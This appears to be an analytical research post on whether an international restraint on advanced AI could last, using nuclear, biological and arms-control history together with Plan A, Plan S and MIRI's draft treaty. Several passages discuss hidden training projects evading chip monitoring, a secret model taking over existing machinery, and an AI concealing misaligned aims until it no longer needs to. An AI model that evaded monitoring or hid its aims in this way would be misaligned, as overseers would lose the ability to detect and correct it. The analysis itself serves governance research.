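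Theft and smuggling spread the technology further. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s and then used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later sold designs and parts to other countries. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme that December.

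Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, even without foreign help or export-controlled parts, and that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

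The spread of nuclear weapons is the closest historical test of the claim that lower costs bring more defection, and it goes against that claim. New nuclear states became rarer after uranium enrichment became cheap. Of the four new nuclear states since 1970, only Pakistan used centrifuges to make the material for its first weapons. India and North Korea used plutonium, and South Africa enriched uranium by a different method.

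If Kemp is right, the table also counts too few states as able to build weapons. Suppose a hundred unarmed states have had that ability since 1990. One success in 37 years is then a rate of 0.03% a year per state, compared with about 0.2% under the narrower definition. The combined rate is the same under both definitions, but each newcomer looks much less dangerous under the broader one.

### Why able states held back

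Kemp thinks most states that gained the ability to build nuclear weapons stopped there because they faced no pressing threat and valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed proliferation. He also gives some credit to the belief that responsible countries don't have nuclear weapons. Libya, and possibly Iraq, instead failed because their governments couldn't run a research programme well. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans similarly treats success as depending on politics as well as engineering. He finds that weapons projects became less efficient over time and objects to the view that easier technology makes the spread of weapons inevitable.

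A state can also gain influence by stopping just short of building a nuclear weapon, because others know that it could build one. Fuhrmann calls this latent nuclear deterrence. He found that when a state gained the ability to build a bomb without racing for one, its foreign policy and its rival's grew 8% to 12% more similar over at least the next six years. When it was racing, they grew 10% to 32% less similar. He argues in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to use this strategy, since they could build a bomb quickly but few observers think they are trying to.

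States under an AI restraint might do the same, keeping chips and engineers ready without starting a prohibited training run. This arrangement could last for decades and then fail quickly in a crisis. Fuhrmann quotes a Japanese defence official who thought Japan would start building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even one without a nuclear warhead. More states could also end up in this position for commercial reasons. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants because an American ban on Russian uranium starting in 2028 could disrupt the fuel supply.

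The nuclear record is good evidence against assuming that every new actor is as dangerous as the first few, but much weaker evidence about companies and small groups. Every nuclear defector has been a state, and states have alliances and trade to lose. Even with cheap centrifuges, a would-be nuclear power also had to do other difficult work, such as designing the weapon and fitting it to a missile. And even if each able actor had a 0.03% chance of successfully defecting each year, a thousand of them would produce a successful defection about every four years.

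*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, takes a more hopeful view of the same history. It argues for an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and points out that humanity has avoided a large-scale nuclear war for over eighty years. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for using force to enforce a ban, and argues that leaders who understood superintelligence would see building it as suicide. The record on nuclear war is encouraging, but ten states acquired nuclear weapons. The page suggests that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough, which is much less than the centuries Ord expects.

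### Biological weapons and cheaper DNA

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows how long a large breach can stay hidden. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got their first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

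The convention had no inspectors, so this breach is weak evidence of how well a verified agreement would work, but it is better evidence about whistleblowers. Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at its height. If it had employed that many for fifteen years, Pasechnik's defection would be one detailed report in 450,000 person-years, a rate more than 4,000 times lower than the 1% a year assumed earlier for members of a secret project. Many employees didn't know what their work was for, and those who did lived in a police state. A government that controls its people's movements could probably keep an AI project secret much longer than a company in an open society could.

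Biology provides a second example of falling costs. Around 2000, companies charged about ten dollars for each base pair, or "letter", of a synthetic gene, and by the early 2020s some charged less than ten cents. The price fell roughly a hundredfold in twenty years, somewhat more slowly than the price of computing. In 2002, American scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from DNA ordered by post. In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had synthesized horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, for about $100,000.

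Nobody is known to have used a synthetic virus in an attack. The two best-known biological attackers of recent decades used natural organisms. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to cause mass deaths with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. In 2001, anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them. So a few people want to cause such harm, but skill in growing and spreading a pathogen has probably limited them more than the price of DNA.

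This record can also test the earlier assumption that each of 180,000 genetic scientists has a one-in-a-million chance a year of ending civilisation. If that were true, civilisation would have had a 14% chance of surviving from 2015 to 2026. Its survival is some evidence against the assumption, but weaker evidence than it seems, because if civilisation had ended, nobody would be left to record it.

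### How long agreements last

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander bases his doubts about a long AI agreement partly on three arms-control agreements. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear forces, and the 2015 Iran deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment. The next table adds two other arms-control treaties and two longer-lived ones. It counts the years until each agreement broke down or reached its planned end, or until 2026 if it is still in force.

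| Agreement | Took effect | Years counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 1994 | 15 | Expired as planned in 2009 |
| New START | 2011 | 12 | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | 2.3 | United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 30 | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | 31 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
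| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 56 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1961 | 65 | In force |

Alexander's three examples include two breakdowns in about 29 years, a hazard of 6.8% a year. At that rate, an agreement has a 3% chance of lasting fifty years. The first five rows together give a hazard of 4.4% and an 11% chance, and all seven give 1.9% and a 39% chance. All three calculations support his view that an agreement would "probably" fall apart within fifty years. But adding one more long-lived treaty, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, would raise the chance of lasting fifty years to about 50%, so the result depends more on the choice of examples than on the calculation.

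Parties to an arms treaty also have to plan for its end. New START let each side deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers, and have up to 800 launchers in total, including those in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on stored launchers was meant to stop either country from quickly expanding its deployed forces. Idle chips pose the same problem for an AI agreement, because they could quickly be put to use.

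The Antarctic Treaty has lasted for decades. It bans military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent, puts territorial claims on hold and lets its main members inspect one another's stations. A later protocol bans mining. No country has openly broken with the treaty, but none has had much to gain by doing so. Antarctica is remote, working there is expensive, and a large military base or mine would be easy to see. A restraint on AI would have to cover work that is profitable, can happen almost anywhere and gets easier to hide as costs fall.

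Scientists have generally avoided germline editing, which means making heritable changes to human embryos, and this case is closer to AI in these respects. CRISPR, a gene-editing method from 2012, made such changes much cheaper and easier. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until scientists had settled questions of safety and society had broadly agreed. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment, and the world learned of the births afterwards.

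He Jiankui believed he was helping people, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint survived because his work directly affected only a few children and few others wanted to follow him. This case supports the premise that cheap tools allow a single determined person to defect, but not the premise that one defection is enough to end a restraint.

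### Limits of the historical evidence

If a restraint has lasted N years without failing, its record is consistent with a yearly chance of failure of up to about 3 ÷ N, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the Antarctic Treaty, this upper limit is 4.6%. Ruling out a yearly chance above 0.1% would take 3,000 years without a failure.

The famous cases of technological restraint aren't a fair sample. People remember treaties that collapsed and dangers that almost came true. They rarely study technologies that everyone ignored, and they can't count undiscovered breaches. If the Soviet Union had lasted another twenty years, its breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention might still be secret, and the convention might still look like a success.

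None of the cases covers several centuries during which a forbidden technology kept getting cheaper. Japan comes closest in length. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, tightly controlled gun-making for more than two centuries without abolishing guns. But Japan was mostly at peace, had little contact with the outside world and faced no steady fall in the price of better weapons. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and its rulers then hurried to buy modern guns.

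Private rewards are also larger for AI than for any of these technologies. A company can't openly sell a nuclear bomb or a biological weapon, and the parents who might pay for an edited embryo are a small market. A capable model can write software, design products and trade shares, and its owner can keep the income without telling anyone which model did the work. The nuclear rates may therefore be too low for companies, though they may be about right for states with similar alliances and fears.

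### Forecasts for an AI agreement

In its *AI 2040* scenario, the AI Futures Project compares its preferred plan, Plan A, with a full pause called Plan S, and considers how long an agreement would last. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes the project's forecast that even a well-implemented Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". If that means even odds of lasting ten years, the chance of collapse is about 7% a year, almost the same as in Alexander's three examples. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives a wider range, from a few years to decades.

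Plan A is instead meant to replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. Alexander reports an estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and the project's calculation that a government using the hidden 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress and a decisive military advantage. By that calculation, the plan has a deadline even if both governments otherwise keep to the agreement.

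The project also describes how the hazard might fall. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes its prediction that AI systems will become much better at enforcing the deal and that reliable lie detection will make agreements "more stable than ever". Anyone who refused a test would then have to justify refusing. Lie detection could help a lot between governments that have agreed to test each other's officials, but it would help less against a small group that no inspector had thought to question.

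## Measures to keep costs high or defection rare

Governments that wanted restraint to last could slow progress in algorithms or chips, keep powerful hardware away from most actors, or catch more attempts to defect. Most people who have proposed such measures want a pause of years or decades, during which researchers would learn to align AI. Sustaining the measures through a reflection lasting centuries would be harder.

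### Compute limits and a ban on research

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress until people can build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. They want nearly every country to join. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

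The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 8-bit numbers, each can perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so together they would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

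These rules reduce the number of actors who could defect and the chance that an attempt succeeds. At first, the limit on chips would keep a year's training below the limit on FLOP. In a year, 16 chips at that speed could perform 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half the amount the draft forbids outright and a thousandth of Grok 4's training run. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, 16 chips running for a year could match Grok 4 after 6.3 years, and a single chip could do so two and a half years later. The coalition would therefore have to keep lowering both limits.

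Article VIII of the draft aims to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Forethought quotes the draft's premise that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and its concession that a research ban is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

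Forethought replies that a cap on compute would by itself slow algorithmic progress, which weakens the case for a ban. That is reasonable for a pause of ten or twenty years, but in a longer one, slow progress makes a ban more valuable. If a ban halves the rate of progress, it doubles the wait for any given fall in cost. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a hundredfold fall takes 4.2 years, and the ban adds another 4.2. At 13% a year, the rate that the Transformer experiments suggest for small runs, the same fall takes about 38 years, and the ban adds another 38.

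It is uncertain whether regulators could slow research that much. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a new training dataset. The paper is too vague for others to reproduce the work fully, and the company's model seems subtly smarter, although standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 employees and a backlog of other complaints. By the time its talks with India make any progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. The commenter thinks such rules could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and that companies willing to bend them would gain. The regulator in this example reviews each new technique, which is harder than enforcing a flat ban, but a flat ban would still require officials to decide what counts as AI research.

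Another commenter in the same discussion wants criminal penalties for passing on advanced AI knowledge, and points out that the United States has long restricted publication about military radar and nuclear weapons. Google's open publication of the Transformer shows how much one paper can speed up a field. A member of the scenario's team replied that, besides the usual objections to restricting speech, such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims. A critical forum post, also titled *AI 2040*, also supports openness, arguing that people cannot understand AI without open, reproducible research.

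This objection is stronger during a long reflection, which is supposed to be a time of free inquiry. The ban could also spread into other sciences. If the brain learns with far fewer operations than current models do, a neuroscientist who discovers how has also found a cheaper way to train AI. Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted, but they also say the list of restricted fields may grow. Over centuries, the list would probably have to grow.

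### Restricting or dismantling chip production

Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. He offers this as an alternative to two futures he finds unacceptable, one in which governments spy on everyone and one in which terrorists can use AI to build biological weapons.

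A milder version would allow some chip production but keep supply tight. A contributor to the AI Futures Project discussion, who appears to work at Lightcone (the organisation that runs LessWrong), calls this "Plan A*". It would let research on algorithms continue and rely on scarce chips to slow it. The contributor thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The estimate of 15 to 30 years came without a calculation. If a forbidden project becomes possible on the remaining chips once algorithms have improved a thousandfold, a wait that long would mean algorithms improving by between 26% and 58% a year. This is much slower than recent progress, though the lower figure is close to the 30% a year that the small Transformer experiments suggest once better data is included. If better data kept efficiency doubling every year, the wait would be only ten years.

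Another participant asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A could not dismantle the whole supply chain. They would destroy much of the existing stock of chips, the chip factories, the EUV machines and the equipment that makes those machines, and break up the teams that know how to use them. The participant expected that if the agreement later collapsed and every country started to race, they would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models again.

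Governments could negotiate a new agreement during those years, so a collapse would be less likely to end the restraint. Suppose the agreement has a 7% chance of collapsing each year, roughly the rate implied by the project's forecast for a full pause. If every collapse is final, the restraint has a 3% chance of lasting fifty years. That chance rises to 17% if governments restore the agreement in time after half of the collapses, and to 70% if they do so after nine out of ten.

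However, 10 to 20 years is only a guess. A country that accepted older technology could start sooner, since TSMC made the A100 without EUV machines. The delay might also change during a long restraint. It would lengthen as skilled engineers retired, but general progress in manufacturing might make old chip designs easier to produce.

One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then matter more. It would not have to compete with the enormous legal data centres that exist under Plan A, so it could be the strongest AI project anywhere. The author imagines a project in 2040 that has improved its algorithms by a factor of ten to a hundred since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research, while governments are still arguing about how to resume development.

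A hundred thousand H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, enough for two and a half training runs the size of Grok 4's. The participant who proposed dismantling the supply chain replied that chips probably break after about five years of use. But at the 9% yearly loss estimated from Meta's data, 39,000 of the chips would still work after ten years, enough for roughly one such run a year.

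The same participant had two better replies. The first was that espionage would be more than 70% likely to reveal the project, and countries that had blown up their own factories would then probably bomb it. The second was that a smart model would have less to work with in a world without large data centres, robots and automated factories. It would have to build them first, and others would notice. Under Plan A, a hidden model that outsmarted the other models could try to take over machinery that already existed.

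Detection at that rate would leave a considerable risk over a long period. If each of two governments had a 1% chance of trying in any year, and 30% of projects went undiscovered, one would escape discovery about every 170 years on average. The participant expects neither government to try, because both would be afraid of AI. Another participant objected that fear only determines where governments set the limit, and that wherever they set it, each could gain power by secretly going a little beyond it. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them, which is true but hard to count on for centuries.

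Controls on chips also raise fears of surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds that AI chips are very different from those in phones and laptops. An H100 costs $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one, and hundreds of smaller chips joined together perform much worse than their combined speed suggests. This is a good answer at present, but after a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, about 5,000 gaming cards could match Grok 4's training run in four months, and after a ten-thousandfold improvement, about 50 could. The controls would then work only if they covered ordinary computers too.

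### A monitored frontier with an end date

Plan A allows for chips getting better and more numerous, and is meant to finish before this makes the agreement unenforceable. It is described in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised their position as the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

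In Astral Codex Ten's account, the United States and China quickly raise their shared ceiling on capability in the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them for alignment research. If all goes well, around 2040 they give trustworthy AI systems authority over the most dangerous decisions.

Rodriguez and Cox list four principles behind the plan: buy time, make all AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the new computing power reversible. Inspections make a secret attempt less likely to succeed, and the rising ceiling makes a successful attempt less likely to end the restraint, because legal AI systems stay ahead of secret ones. But the plan deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, so more actors become capable of an attempt.

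By one estimate, governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a project using the rest would need more than a decade. This estimate depends on the hidden project having far less computing power than the rest of the world. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates are less certain than such precise figures imply. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty".

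One of the scenario's authors estimates around a 10% chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by then. Over ten years, these equal annual risks of roughly 1% and 7%. In this forecast, political collapse is a much larger danger than secret training. But even without the political risk, a constant 1% annual risk would leave the restraint only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

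The end date limits how long these risks can accumulate. In the nuclear comparison, where five states could train a forbidden model, the yearly risk was 1.5%. At that rate, a restraint has an 86% chance of lasting ten years and a 22% chance of lasting a hundred. But according to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

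Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, partly by requiring companies to publish their discoveries. Companies that can't profit from secrecy should invest less in research. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion objected that the first company to use an idea still has an advantage. Another participant reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, had conceded in an interview that regulation would have to do most of the slowing. Another drawback is that published methods remain available to defectors if the restraint lasts longer than planned. This may be acceptable for a plan that ends in 2040, but over two centuries the published methods could give defectors a complete set of instructions.

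The forum post that defends open research also criticizes Plan A as "only half of a deal". Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's data centres, but not how they would decide what to allow. The voting rule could matter a great deal in a long restraint. If lowering a limit requires unanimous consent, one reluctant country can block the change while better algorithms make the limit useless. That country couldn't weaken the restraint by refusing to vote if limits fell automatically every year unless all parties agreed to keep them.

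One of the scenario's authors calls Plan S, the full pause, a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The usual objection is that the agreement would break down before people had made use of the time. A supporter of a long pause answered that people could use it to raise human intelligence, for example by genetic means, and then leave the hard questions to wiser successors. The author replied that a large rise across the whole population would take at least forty years, even if everything went extremely quickly. If a pause had a 7% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 6% chance of lasting forty years.

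### The overhang and the software-first alternative

An agreement that lets the stock of chips grow could be more dangerous to break than one that doesn't. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the chips to dry wood piled up inside a city while a fire waits outside the gates. Plan A stops a software intelligence explosion just before it would begin, around 2030, but computing power then grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast. That gives

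speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

or 25 times after the first hundredfold increase and 625 times after the second.

A LessWrong reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute is not the only input, and that some steps take time however many chips there are. For example, more chips will not shorten a week-long wait to see how an attempt went. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that such waiting takes up a tenth of a year-long explosion.

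| Year the deal breaks down | Compute relative to 2030 | Length with the full speed-up | Length if a tenth is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 365 days | 365 days |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 37 days |

The waiting makes a large difference, because governments might manage to respond in 37 days but could hardly do so in 14 hours. Even with the waiting, the explosion would be about ten times as fast as without the agreement.

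Under Plan A, the overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Companies publish new algorithms and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough computing power to start an intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks how much this matters depends on how bad things would have been without an agreement. Making an explosion faster changes little if one was coming anyway and was 99% likely to kill everyone, but Plan A could make things much worse if a chip shortage would have prevented one and the risk of extinction was 10%.

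*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the scenario addresses this problem by making the new chips easy to destroy. Each side would hold switches that could disable the other's chips. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If either side broke the deal, both would lose what they had built since it began.

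Forethought doubts that governments would go through with this. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here it would discourage governments from acting, because one that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. To stop the rival from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Hesitating for a few days could be fatal. The plan would be even harder to carry out with more than two powers. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, for example, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

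Forethought therefore leans toward the opposite order, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. This would lower the hardware rate and keep the stock of chips from growing. It would also keep options open, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips that already existed.

Forethought acknowledges two large drawbacks. The first is that developers with little compute may have to use smaller models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read, which makes hidden aims harder to detect, whereas developers with plenty can build big models that reason in readable text. The second is that software is much more likely than chips to leak to secret projects. Better security would reduce this risk, as would algorithms that work well only on a large scale or on the special hardware of legal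 projects. Forethought is unsure which order is safer overall.

The second drawback is very serious for a restraint that has to last centuries. If a software-first programme makes algorithms a hundred times as efficient and the methods leak, a billion-dollar training run costs $10 million from then on. Even governments willing to destroy data centres can't make people forget a method. The argument about keeping options open therefore counts both for and against the software-first order. That order seems better for a slowdown of a decade or two that ends in superintelligence, and worse for a long wait at a fixed level. For the long wait, the safest approach would be to restrict both hardware and algorithm research, as MIRI's draft does, though this would harm research and industry.

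### Guardianship by more capable AI

Forethought suggests addressing the problem of hesitation by letting very reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a broader handover, in which AI would run the whole "sovereignty layer" of government, such as control of nuclear weapons, and people would decide everyday policy. Forethought mentions in a footnote that aligned AI might also enforce a ban on dangerous algorithms indefinitely. AI systems in these roles could support a long reflection without deciding its outcome.

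They would have to stay ahead of any defector. If everyone has access to the same algorithms at first, the guardians' lead equals their advantage in computing power, and afterwards

lead after t years = starting lead × (guardians' yearly growth ÷ defector's yearly growth)ᵗ

Suppose a defector has 1.5% of the world's chips and the guardians can use all the rest, which gives the guardians a lead of about 66 to 1. If the defector's effective compute grows by 10% a year and the guardians' models never change, the lead lasts 44 years. If the guardians improve by 5% a year, it lasts 90 years.

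But every improvement to the guardians could introduce a flaw. Alexander recognises part of this problem when he writes that proving a superintelligence safe is harder than proving a human-level system safe. If the guardians need a new generation every ten years, and each generation has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw, they have a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years without one. Guardians that never change avoid this risk but eventually lose their lead.

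A lead in capability also doesn't guarantee that the guardians find every project. If cheaper training leads to a hundred times as many attempts, the share they miss has to fall to a hundredth of what it was to keep the risk constant. Guardians that catch 90% of attempts at first would later have to catch 99.9%. The projects would be much smaller by then, so the guardians would probably need access to a great many private computers.

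Guardians could instead control the means a defector might use to do irreversible harm, as the AI in Alexander's example does by refusing to launch nuclear missiles. They might also control rocket launches and the machines that make DNA. These controls would make a successful defection less likely to end the restraint, and they would require less surveillance of ordinary computing. But they would protect only against dangers someone had foreseen, and a very capable forbidden model might find others.

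Deciding when to hand over authority involves a trade-off between two risks. Let p be the chance that the guardians have a hidden flaw if people hand over now, and h the yearly hazard without them. Waiting another year makes sense if

expected fall in p during the year > h × (1 − p)

If p is 20% and the hazard is 7% a year, another year of checking is worthwhile only if it reduces p by more than 5.6 percentage points. If the hazard is 0.5%, the reduction only has to exceed 0.4 points. A safer restraint therefore gives researchers more time to make the guardians trustworthy. But estimating p would be very hard. Kokotajlo warns in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox that a capable system with the wrong aims might understand its situation and hide those aims until it no longer needed to, in which case years of good behaviour would reveal little about p.

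Even guardians that worked perfectly would give enormous power to whoever chose their aims. Kokotajlo contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator at home. Superintelligence would be useful for almost everything, including domestic politics, and Kokotajlo sees a real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy. This is one reason Plan A requires companies to publish exactly which values they put into their systems and spreads AI across many companies and countries.

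Spreading AI widely does not remove the danger. Forethought worries that Plan A would leave China much stronger if the deal failed. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the United States has 35% and China has 20%, along with access to all published algorithms. Forethought fears that a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. It also says that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

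If several countries each ran their own guardians, none could easily rule the others, but each might defect with the strongest systems in the world. Five sets of guardians, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of serving a defection by their own government, would together bring the yearly hazard to about 0.5%. Governments could require guardians from several countries to agree before any of them used a dangerous power. This would reduce the risk of abuse, but it could delay a response to a real defector, and guardians were supposed to prevent that hesitation.

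The reflection could also fail even if guardians stopped every defector. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion expected some religious believers to ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others to copy them to show their loyalty. Another participant thought that few people would choose a faith that never changed. The first replied that imitation and social pressure would be enough to spread the practice without anyone planning it. Guardians that only prevented irreversible projects would have no reason to interfere, even if many people could no longer change their minds.
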